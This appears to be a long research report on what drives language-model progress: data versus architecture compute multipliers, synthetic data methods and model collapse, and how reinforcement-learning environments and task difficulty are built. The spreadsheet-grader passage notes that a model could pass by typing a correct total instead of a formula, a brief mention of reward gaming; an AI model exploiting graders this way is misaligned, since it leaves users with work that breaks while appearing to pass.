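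Converting scores into computation can also cause a shortfall, even if the scores add up exactly. Small models do little better than chance on many multiple-choice tests, and their scores may rise faster once they start to learn the material. In that case, gaining a point takes more computation for a weak model than for a stronger one. The new recipe might add the same number of points on either corpus, but those points would correspond to less computation on the new corpus.

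Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap. When they multiplied the savings from individual changes to a language model, they got a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes saved only a factor of 7.9. On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain was 67% of the sum of the separate gains, compared with 71% for Patel and Han's figures.

The gains from the corpus and the recipe overlap, so the credit each gets depends on which improves first. If the corpus improves first, it saves a factor of 12, and the new recipe adds a factor of 1.25. If the recipe improves first, it saves a factor of 3.7, and the corpus adds a factor of about 4. Data accounts for more of the combined gain in either order, with a 92% share in the first and 52% in the second.

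The measurements are also far too uncertain to support a ratio as precise as 3.24. Patel and Han extrapolated some of their points, and their error bars cover only one standard deviation, so roughly a third of repeated measurements would normally fall outside them.

### Easy tests and small models

The choice of benchmarks probably favours data. A classifier that selects clear, educational text tends to produce a corpus that resembles the material behind English multiple-choice questions. Mohri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which filtering with a quality classifier improved benchmark results but did not necessarily improve a model's predictions of high-quality text. Patel and Han's multiplier doesn't separate general improvement from gains due to a closer match to the test.

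The size of the training runs matters even more. At the common ratio of twenty tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText, the 2019 corpus, contains more text than that, so a run of this size would not exhaust it. An experiment at this scale can show the value of cleaner text, but it can show almost nothing about the value of more text.

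With 10²³ operations, the same ratio requires about 580 billion tokens, which would mean repeating the 2019 OpenWebText corpus 64 times. Jha and colleagues found that the loss of ordinary models rose slightly at eight repetitions and sharply beyond 64. OpenWebText would therefore handicap a large run much more than it did Patel and Han's experiment, and the multiplier for data could well be higher.

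But careful filtering probably matters less at larger scale, as Patel and Han themselves suspect. Spam takes up capacity that a small model needs for useful material, while a large model has capacity to spare. Strict filters also leave less text, so a long training run has to repeat it.

Mohri and colleagues tested this by taking a random sample of 670 million tokens from the unfiltered pool and comparing it with five filtered versions of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version, many times over. For a model with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions seemed likely to stay ahead of the unfiltered text permanently. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five.

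They even added documents with the words in random order. The smallest model got worse, but given enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these additions. A shuffled page about France still shows that "Paris" and "France" occur together, which a large enough model can apparently use.

These results don't imply that laboratories should stop filtering now. Mohri and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating across many orders of magnitude, that the full pool of 240 trillion tokens might overtake its rule-filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations. That is a hundred billion times the largest budget in Patel and Han's experiment.

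Very strict filters could become harmful much earlier. *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports that training only on the highest-quality tier of a dataset hurt performance beyond about 10²¹ operations. Keeping the weaker documents and labelling each by quality worked better. Jha and colleagues found that unfiltered text that never repeated beat strictly filtered text repeated 32 times, although they think a moderate filter would probably beat both.

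*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found the opposite with German text, where models did better on repeated high-quality documents than on a random selection. Those models had 350 million parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, which takes roughly 2×10²⁰ operations. We still expect strict filtering to help at that scale, so the result doesn't conflict with the others. The multiplier for data depends on how much filtering suits the compute budget, and Patel and Han measured it at budgets where strict filters work well.

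### When data and design depend on each other

Larger runs also cast doubt on the idea that data and design contribute independently. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized sub-networks, so adding parameters adds little computation per token. Jha and colleagues compared such models with ordinary ones that used the same number of parameters for each token. The mixture-of-experts models were better when trained on unique data but worse when the data repeated 32 times, because their extra parameters made it easier to memorize the text.

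So a change in model design that helps when text is plentiful can make a model worse when text is scarce. Heavy dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, restored the advantage of the mixture-of-experts models even at 64 repetitions, but no such method fully made up for the lack of new text. Patel and Han would have seen little of this interaction, since every corpus has enough text for runs of their size.

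A compute multiplier is also a poor measure of improvements that make a training run possible at all. As runs get larger, the updates can become unstable, or the chips can run out of memory. Patel and Han argue that model research contributed mainly by removing such obstacles. FlashAttention, for example, reorganizes the attention calculation so that it moves less data in and out of memory. In an experiment with small models, techniques like this save little or nothing. If the 2019 recipe fails at 10²⁵ operations, no finite multiplier describes the advantage of a recipe that works.

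Patel and Han's result concerns efficiency at a small, fixed budget. Much of the improvement in language models came from larger budgets, which model research helped make usable. It would therefore be wrong to summarize six years of progress as data mattering more than model design.

### The case for model design

Gundlach and colleagues studied a longer period, from 2012 to 2023, and reached a very different conclusion about the source of efficiency gains. To explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient over that time, they removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced it by less than a factor of 10.

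They then compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent network that researchers commonly used for language before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The benefit from changes to the transformer since 2017 did not grow with scale in this way.

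The other large gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training data. Following guidance from 2020, developers put most additional compute into larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that they should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. The benefit of the newer rule grows with the size of the training run.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training runs of 2023 and calculated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and the new balance between parameters and tokens accounts for a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

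This calculation excludes gains from better data. Gundlach and colleagues found estimates in other papers that better data had saved up to a factor of 3, but considered them too uncertain to include. The 88% is therefore a share of only the gains they could account for, and it can't be compared directly with Patel and Han's figures, which are shares of a different total.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found came from the transformer, which appeared in 2017, before Patel and Han's starting point. Both studies also found fairly modest savings from later changes to the transformer in small runs. The Chinchilla rule is hard to classify. Gundlach and colleagues count it as an algorithm, but following it requires a much larger corpus.

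In its review, Epoch AI questions the extrapolation. The experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ operations, and those with LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷, but the conclusion is about runs of around 10²³. Over that range, a small error in the slope of a line produces a large error in the extrapolated result. The review also quotes a total gain of more than 20,000 from the project, about six times the 3,360 that Gundlach and colleagues report, so the total is sensitive to the details.

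The review concludes that data and scale-dependent changes both matter, but that it is unclear whether together they account for the measured progress. Its best guess is that developers need 10 times less computation each year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. This includes post-training, which Patel and Han left out. Even the older estimate of 3 times a year would compound to more than 700 times over six years, compared with their combined figure of 15 times.

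Distillation could explain part of this gap. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT with 3% of the training computation. Such figures leave out the computation used to train the larger model, so they overstate the saving for anyone who has to train both. Scale-dependent gains could explain another part, because small experiments can't detect them. But Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and it thinks better data explains this more easily.

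Patel had earlier drawn a similar conclusion from how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the lag is only about four months. Competitors can train on a closed model's answers from its public interface, but those answers don't reveal its architecture or training settings. Patel argues that catching up should take longer if such secrets were the main source of progress. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a closed model's answers reflect everything that made it good, including its design. A competitor who trains on them benefits from design improvements without learning what they were.

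### Evidence from inside a laboratory

Researchers don't appear to have repeated Patel and Han's experiment at a much larger scale. The closest evidence on frontier pretraining comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. None of the models had trained on this code, and OpenAI measured them before reinforcement learning or other post-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models.

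In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training.

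If that is right, better pretraining data can't have driven much of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. But the test is narrow because it measures loss on only one body of code. Pretraining data rich in mathematics or worked answers could make a model more useful without making it much better at predicting OpenAI's software. According to the article, the researcher Toby Ord suspects that a measurement artifact affects the shape of the curve.

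Pachocki credits the acceleration of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, without saying how much of the research was on data. The fixed test doesn't show how much of the progress came from data, because OpenAI could have lowered the loss by improving its model design or by training on more and better code. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to train an older design on its newest corpus and its newest design on an older corpus, and publish both results.

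## What can synthetic data add that its source lacks?

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written or rewritten. Developers now use huge amounts of it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, puts the synthetic part of their training data at about 10 trillion tokens. Its usefulness is puzzling, because a model's output shouldn't contain more information about the world than the model had already learned.

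Information theory has a precise version of the objection, called the data processing inequality. Let W stand for the facts about the world, D for a corpus, and S for text written by a model that learned only from D. S then depends on W only through D, so

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D),

where I(W; S) is the number of bits that S reveals about W. Random choices during generation make the text varied, but they carry no facts. An ideal learner who already has D gains nothing from S.

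The inequality no longer applies once something besides D shapes the text. For example, the generator may have learned from other data, a checker may have removed wrong answers, or a person may have chosen what to generate. Computation adds no information about W, but it can still help a learner with limited time, as the work on epiplexity showed.

### Rephrasing

In rephrasing, a model rewrites existing documents, and developers train on the rewrites alongside the originals or instead of them. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the procedure for factual text:

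1. A program splits a long document into chunks, because models tend to lose detail when they rewrite a long text in one go.
2. A language model rewrites the chunks in order, with the surrounding text as context. The prompt asks for a particular style or point of view.
3. The program joins the rewritten chunks into a complete document.
4. An automated check compares the meaning of each new passage with its source.

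The Kimi team tested this on Wikipedia text with an early version of the model, measuring accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes through it | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite of each document | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewrites of each document | 1 | 28.94% |

In every case, the model trained on each document ten times. Variety cannot explain the whole gain, because replacing ten repeats of the original with ten repeats of a single rewrite brought 3.6 of the 5.2 points without adding any variety. Either the rewritten style was easier to learn from or the rewriter added knowledge of its own. For the final training run, the team rephrased each corpus at most twice.

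The style of rephrasing matters a good deal. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them rephrased web text, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on the filtered web corpus DCLM without any rephrasing gave a score of 13.8. Rewriting pages as Wikipedia-style prose gave 13.1, turning them into tables with a question attached gave 14.8, and turning them into mathematical word problems gave 15.3.

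Using a larger model to rewrite the text did not help. With the word-problem prompt, the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 produced better training text than the 27-billion-parameter version, with scores of 15.3 and 14.8. The larger model knows far more, so it should have done better if rephrasing worked mainly by passing on the rewriter's knowledge. The human decision to ask for word problems or tables seems to have contributed more than that knowledge did.

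Some of that contribution probably comes from the synthetic data resembling the benchmarks rather than being better data. With the best generator, the table format raised the score on SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension benchmark, by 18.7 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points to an average of 12 benchmarks. The same format lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that resemble the benchmark.

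### A rewriter trained on the same data

The cleanest test would use a generator trained only on data the student also gets. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of educational web text, giving it the same number of parameters as the student. To make it follow instructions, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 documents that a much stronger model, GLM-5.2, had rewritten. They then used the rewriter to convert the whole corpus into FAQs, tables, tutorials and mathematical expositions, and trained a new student on a mixture of originals and rewrites.

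Student models trained only on the original text began to get worse after about three passes through it. Those trained on a mix of original text and rewrites reached a lower loss at every model size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest student, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at the smallest computing budget to 71% at the largest, which was enough for 24 passes through the original text. On question answering, however, students trained only on the original text did better at budgets of up to six passes.

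The budgets include the compute used for rewriting but not for training the rewriter. This omission matters little here because the rewriter was trained in one pass through the corpus, which would add about 4% to the largest budget, and students without rewrites could not have used the extra compute anyway.

So rewrites can help even when almost all of the rewriter's knowledge comes from the student's own corpus. The rest comes from the 7 million tokens of fine-tuning data from GLM-5.2, which may have taught the rewriter what a useful explanation looks like, and from the people who chose the four formats.

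Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, compare rephrasing with an old technique in image recognition, in which engineers blur or otherwise alter training pictures so that a network learns to recognize a cat in any of them. A model that reads the same page sixteen times starts to memorize its wording. If the wording changes each time, only the content is left to learn. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the facts were already in the corpus and the model had failed to extract them.

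The team trained models with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. Adding 32 rewrites of each document lowered the loss on new web text from 3.55 to 3.41, an improvement that would otherwise have needed about 1.48 times as much real text. The gain had levelled off by then. The team got a larger gain, equivalent to using 1.80 times as much real text, by cutting each document into pieces and having a model insert an explanation of how each part leads to the next.

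These explanations came from Llama 3.1 8B, a much stronger model than the students, so they may have contained some of its knowledge. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a student five times larger. The larger student gained more, whereas it should have gained less if the improvement came mainly from the generator's knowledge.

They also tried data that a model of the student's own size, trained on the same text, wrote without a source document. Training on this data improved a single student, but averaging the predictions of many such students worked only as well as averaging those of ordinary models. Rephrased data improved even these averages. However, the rephrased data both drew on source documents and came from a stronger generator, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

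### Textbooks on demand

A generator can also write new documents. Microsoft made this approach famous with its Phi models, first released in 2023. These small models were trained partly on synthetic "textbooks", on the theory that clear explanations teach more per token than ordinary web pages. According to Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Microsoft claimed particular benefits for reasoning in its report on the later Phi-4, but conceded that such data ground a model less firmly in facts and may lead it to make up more of them.

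Kang and colleagues tested a recipe of this kind. They drew keywords at random from web pages, prompted a 7-billion-parameter model to write textbook chapters on those topics, and varied the prompts for different audiences. They also had the same model rephrase web pages, and trained more than 1,000 models on various data mixtures.

Training on textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss than training on unfiltered web text. A mixture with one third textbooks reached a lower loss than the web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks did not. Rephrased text worked better than textbooks. Models learned no faster from rephrased text alone than from web text, but with a mixture containing one third rephrased text, they reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets. This speedup somewhat overstates the benefit of rephrasing, because the baseline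 was a raw crawl, and cleaning up messy pages while rephrasing them has some of the same effect as filtering.

The difference makes sense given where the content comes from. A rephrased page keeps its source's facts, including obscure ones. A chapter written from a keyword contains only what the generator can recall about the topic, and a 7-billion-parameter model recalls common facts best.

Synthetic textbooks can be based on retrieved documents. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), from Tencent, grouped related documents, planned a table of contents and generated books from them. Midtraining on these synthetic books scored 1.09 points higher on average than midtraining on natural books. Training on the same generated text, but with every section treated as a separate document, lowered the score by 1.02 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from keeping related sections together, which changes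 how the text is arranged but adds no facts.

### Distillation and the missing computation

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, and the student learns to predict the answers token by token. If developers have access to the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn to match those instead. The probabilities carry more information than the text because they also show which other tokens the teacher was likely to produce.

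Distillation is easy to explain, because the teacher has learned from data that the student never saw. Open developers use it routinely. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes using stronger open models as well as in-house ones to generate new synthetic text for a model with 8.2 trillion tokens of training data.

In a second set of experiments, Roberts and colleagues measured how much one model can pass to another through rewrites. This time they used an outside rewriter, SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters and had far more training than any of the students. The largest student had 22 billion parameters and was trained with 10²² operations. With 32% rewrites in its training data, its average loss on text from 16 sources was 0.983 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 1.061 for natural text alone and 0.972 for the rewriter itself.

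A third of the gain over natural text came from one source, a collection of computer code. The student's natural text contained little code, but SmolLM2, the rewriter, had trained on a lot of it, so the rewriter's own training data clearly contributed to this part of the gain.

The student also beat its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, and the paper takes this as evidence that the rewriter's ability doesn't cap the student's. The conclusion is probably right, but the count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. On six of those ten sources, the student trained without rewrites had already beaten the rewriter. On the other four, the student trained with rewrites won by at most 0.008 bits per byte.

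The paper notes that the student used only a tenth of the computation that went into the rewriter. That sounds like a tenfold saving until we add up what the whole project needed. If k models share one teacher, the full cost of each student is

C = C_student + C_generation + C_teacher / k.

Roberts and colleagues count the first two terms, which is more than most studies do. Writing the text took less than 2% of the student's compute budget because the rewriter was much smaller. But training the rewriter, SmolLM2, had taken about 1.1×10²³ operations. Training it just for this student would bring the total to 1.2×10²³ operations, twelve times the stated budget.

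DistilBERT is an even more extreme case. Training it took 3% of the computation used to train BERT, its teacher, which is about a 33-fold saving if only the student is counted. If BERT had been trained only to produce DistilBERT, the total would be 103% of BERT's training computation, so there would be no saving. If ten students shared the teacher, each would account for 13%, a saving of nearly eightfold.

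Each of these figures is right for some purpose. A company that downloads an open model pays nothing for that model's training, so only the student's cost matters to its budget. But that cost is misleading when researchers use it to estimate how much more efficient the whole field has become. Epoch AI adds that a laboratory whose largest training run used 10²⁵ operations can distil the resulting model into a cheaper one, but can't use distillation to get a better model from another 10²⁵ operations. Distillation is therefore a better explanation for rapid catching up than for progress at the frontier.

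### Keeping the answers that pass

Where a program can check answers, a model can produce training data that are more accurate than its usual output:

1. Engineers collect problems with checkable answers, such as calculations with a known result or programming tasks with tests.
2. A model writes many answers to each problem.
3. The checker accepts or rejects each answer.
4. Engineers train a model on the accepted answers. It is often the same model that wrote them.

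Suppose a share p of the answers are right, and the checker accepts a share a of the right ones and a share s of the wrong ones. Among the answers that remain, the share that are right is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·s).

If 100 of 1,000 answers are right, a checker that accepts all the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones keeps 100 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so about 85% of the kept answers are right. If it accepts only 0.1% of the wrong ones, that share rises to about 99%.

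| Right before filtering | Right after filtering, 2% slip rate | Right after filtering, 0.1% slip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 85% | 99% |
| 1% | 34% | 91% |

A checker that works well on moderately hard problems can fail badly on very hard ones, because there are more wrong answers to let through. If it accepts 2% of wrong answers, the errors are tolerable when one answer in ten is right, but when only one in a hundred is right, most of the resulting training data will be wrong.

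Filtering also skews the data towards easy problems. Suppose a model attempts two problems 100 times each, and it solves the first half the time and the second 1% of the time. We would expect to keep 50 answers to the first and one to the second. Engineers can reduce this imbalance by limiting how many answers they keep per problem, but filtering can't supply correct answers to problems the model never solves.

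Whether a verdict adds information depends on the checker. A reference answer that a person worked out, or a laboratory measurement, may contain information the generator hasn't learned. A program that only repeats a calculation adds computation but no facts about the world. In practice, this distinction rarely matters for training the student model, which learns from better answers either way.

Some developers deliberately leave synthetic data unverified. *K2-Horizon* reports that most of its synthetic data was not checked against reference answers for mathematics or test runs for code. The team argues that strict filtering would discard too much data and make the rest less diverse. They use compression to measure diversity, since repetitive text compresses more, and report that their synthetic data compresses about as much as natural web text and code.

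Niklaus and colleagues found support for this view when they asked two models of similar size for word problems. Every sampled output from Qwen 3 had a separate problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's contained a complete solution, yet the model trained on SmolLM2's data performed better. Of 1,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 115 began with the same text, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times.

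This evidence is indirect, because the two generators differ in other ways and nobody filtered the output of either. The case for tolerating errors is also strongest in pretraining, where a flawed solution still contains plenty of ordinary mathematical language. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate its examples, including their mistakes.

### Model collapse

If models train on the output of earlier models, errors and omissions could build up with each generation. Shumailov and colleagues formalized this idea as model collapse in 2023. In their language experiment, they fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement corpus, fine-tuned the next model on that corpus, and repeated the cycle. The models got steadily worse at predicting real text. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

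Rare material goes first, even if the model makes no mistakes. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain village, and a perfect model of the corpus generates a million new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the village is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%.

If developers replace the old corpus with the new one, each generation is another chance to lose a village permanently. If they add the new documents to the old ones instead, the original mention stays in the data but makes up a smaller share of it.

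In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the training data at each model generation with adding new data to the existing set. Performance deteriorated when the data were replaced but not when they accumulated. Developers who mix synthetic text with a large stock of real text are much closer to accumulating data than to replacing them. Rephrasing offers some further protection because each rewrite starts from a real document. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that repeated training on generated text can thin out rare content and that edited real text is more robust.

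Synthetic data may still do harm even when the real data is kept. Kang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which as little as 1% synthetic data harmed a small model trained on children's stories. In their own tests, rephrased text caused no such damage at any scale they tried, but the higher losses from textbook-style data resembled what the theory of collapse predicts.

They also tested only one generation of synthetic data, whereas the web now contains text from many generations of models. Roberts and colleagues used only web pages archived before 2023 to limit the machine-written text in their "natural" data. A laboratory that needs recent knowledge can't exclude newer pages, and it may not be able to tell how much of its "natural" text came from models.

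## What does a reinforcement-learning environment contain, and how is its difficulty set?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in an environment, and each task has its own prompt and grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for an Epoch AI newsletter in January 2026, report that the industry uses "environment" and "task" loosely. A coding environment often has only one task, because preparing another repository takes fairly little work, while a copy of a spreadsheet program may have hundreds.

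*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a reinforcement-learning environment by its possible states, the available actions, the probability that an action turns one state into another, what the model can observe, and the reward. In a software environment, the state includes every file on the disk, but the model sees only what its commands print, so to fix a bug it has to search for the faulty line first.

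### One software task

Suppose an open-source program adds up sales files and crashes when a file is empty. A developer has already fixed the bug in a pull request, a set of changes that other developers review before they accept it. Engineers can turn this piece of history into a task:

1. They restore the repository to the commit (saved version) just before the fix. They pack it into a container, an isolated file system that a computer can copy and restart for each attempt.
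2. They give the model tools. In *daVinci-Dev* (2026), it can edit files, run shell commands and run tests.
3. They write a prompt, often from the original bug report.
4. They hold back the tests that came with the fix. Some of these tests fail on the old code and have to pass after the repair. Others already pass and have to keep passing, which catches a repair that breaks something else.
5. The model makes several attempts, or rollouts, each in a fresh copy of the container. It might reproduce the crash, find the function responsible, edit it and run the program again.
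6. When a rollout ends, a script adds the hidden tests and runs them. Under the rule in *SWE-World* (2026), the score is 1 if every test in both groups passes and 0 otherwise.
7. The training program compares the scores and updates the weights.

Before using a coding task, engineers check that its tests fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix. *BeyondSWE* (2026) runs the tests five times and discards tasks whose results vary, because an unstable test would reward or punish the model at random.

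*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) created coding tasks without needing bug reports, by removing working features from open-source programs and asking the model to write them again. An AI agent ran the original code to find out what each feature should do, and wrote tests from the results. In half the tasks, the original solution was more than 142 lines long.

The training run used 32 rollouts per task, each with up to 500 turns and about 516,000 tokens. A single task could therefore produce 16.5 million tokens, while the grader returned only a one or a zero for each rollout. After training on 5,545 tasks, the model passed 21.7% of the problems in DeepSWE, a separate coding benchmark, up from 10.0%. It also read and searched more before its first edit, about 40 times per rollout late in training, up from 27 early on. The tests checked only the finished code, so the model picked up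 this habit because it helped produce code that passed.

### Websites and spreadsheets

A test can check a bug fix by running the changed files. A task on a website may end in a booking or a sent message, and training on the real site would mean making thousands of real bookings, so builders make copies of the site. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes such a copy as application code, a database, and an interface through which the grader can query the database. Engineers can reset everything after each attempt.

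*Fara-1.5* (2026) uses six synthetic sites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. If the task is to move a meeting to Friday, the grader checks the database for the new date. Checking the database is safer than judging from a screenshot, because a page can show a confirmation message even when the date is wrong. If the task is only to find something, such as the cheapest two-bedroom flat, the grader compares the model's answer with one the builders worked out in advance.

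A copied site can have faults of its own. If its search filter ignores the number of bedrooms, a model that uses the filter correctly will get the wrong answer. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies are too buggy to be useful. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that three changes together made synthetic sites more reliable and improved the models trained on them: checking whether each task is feasible, checking whether the site's state is consistent, and giving rewards more often.

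*Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) built its spreadsheet tasks from forum posts in which people attached a workbook and asked for help. A coding agent read the replies and produced a finished workbook as the reference answer. During training, the model works in Microsoft Excel, with tools for finding cells, filling in formulas and deleting rows. The grader then opens the edited workbook, recalculates it and compares particular cells with the reference.

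Matching cells is a simple test, but it can miss what the user wanted. If the user needed a formula and the model types in the correct total instead, it will pass unless the grader also checks formulas, and the total will be wrong as soon as someone changes a sales figure. The coding agent's mistakes also become part of the reference answer. A small Qwen3 model improved from 12.0% to 23.4% on a public spreadsheet benchmark, but better tools and instructions contributed to this gain as well as training.

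### How scores become weight updates

The training program has to turn the scores into a decision about which rollouts to encourage. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the score. GRPO saves that expense by comparing each rollout with others at the same task. If G rollouts receive scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

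A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 32 rollouts fix the sales program. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. The update makes the tokens in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failures less likely, by raising

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t min[ρ_it A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

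|o_i| is the number of tokens in rollout i. The ratio ρ_it is the probability of token t in that rollout under the new weights, divided by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout. The clip function removes the benefit of pushing this ratio beyond a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, so that one batch can't change the model too much. The last term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference version of itself.

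Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the model finds the cause of the crash and then makes a typo in the repair, the update discourages the correct diagnosis along with the typo. The method relies on other rollouts in which the same diagnosis leads to success.

Dividing by the standard deviation also affects which tasks have most influence. It increases the advantages for tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In a group of 32 rollouts, the successes have 2.9 times as much total weight when half pass as when only one does. Without the division, the ratio is 8.3. Ye and colleagues switched the division off, which gave tasks of middling difficulty more influence, so this optimizer setting can act as part of the curriculum.

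### When every attempt scores the same

If every rollout passes or every rollout fails, each score equals the mean and all the advantages are zero. The model learns nothing from the scores. If the rollouts are independent and each passes with probability p, the chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 88% |
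| 1% | 85% | 53% | 28% |
| 2% | 72% | 27% | 8% |
| 3% | 61% | 14% | 2% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The table is symmetrical, so a task with a pass rate of 98% wastes as many groups as one with a pass rate of 2%. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a laboratory would need about 16 groups of 64, or more than a thousand rollouts, to expect one group with mixed results.

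This explains why several people told Barber and Denain that they want tasks with a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. In 64 rollouts, a task with a true pass rate of 2% has a 27% chance of producing no successes, and a task with a true pass rate of 0.5% has a 27% chance of producing at least one. Builders who require one success in 64 rollouts will therefore reject some useful tasks and keep some that are too hard.

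One interviewee also suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. A likely reason is that the model can improve by at most 30 percentage points on such a task, and the same computing power might teach it more on a harder one. The formula can't explain this rule, because 64 rollouts at a 70% pass rate will almost certainly include both successes and failures.

A laboratory therefore needs tasks of varied difficulty. The same post describes a possible mixture with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. The model can't learn from the tasks with a 0% pass rate at first, but training on the easier ones may enable it to solve some of them. A task's difficulty changes as the model learns, even if the task stays the same, so builders have to keep measuring it against the current model.

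A pass rate of zero may also mean that a task is broken. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) found far more poor-quality tasks among those that a model never solved than among those it solved often. Some of the poor-quality tasks had instructions of only a few words, and others referred to private discussions that the model couldn't read. More computing power won't help with such tasks. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept a task with a zero pass rate only if a person had solved it without seeing the answer.

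Ye and colleagues tested whether screening tasks improves training. They discarded tasks with leaked solutions or faulty tests, and those that a strong model always passed or always failed. A model trained on 3,000 of the remaining tasks did better on all three evaluations than one trained on about 8,000 unscreened tasks. A model trained on all 5,545 remaining tasks outscored the one trained on unscreened tasks by 4.6 percentage points on DeepSWE, but by only 0.6 on SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Screening changed both the quality of the tests and the difficulty of the tasks, so we can't tell which contributed more.

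### Dynamic sampling

Tasks become easier as the model improves, so screening them before training isn't enough. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, rechecks difficulty throughout the run using a method called dynamic sampling. It samples 16 answers to each mathematics problem, discards any problem whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing new problems until it has a batch of 512 with mixed results.

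Adding it raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the system's techniques. But the developers added the techniques one at a time, this one last, so it might have contributed a different amount on its own.

Discarded answers still take computing power to generate. If every problem had a pass rate of 2%, the program would need about 1,850 problems, and almost 30,000 answers, to fill a batch of 512. *DAPO* argues that the extra answers needn't slow training much, because a few very long answers often determine how long a batch takes. In its test, the model reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling than without it.

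*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues against dynamic sampling because it discards the hardest problems. With 16 answers per problem, it discards a problem with a 1% pass rate 85% of the time, although a larger group might have included a correct answer. The paper proposes sampling more answers for hard problems.

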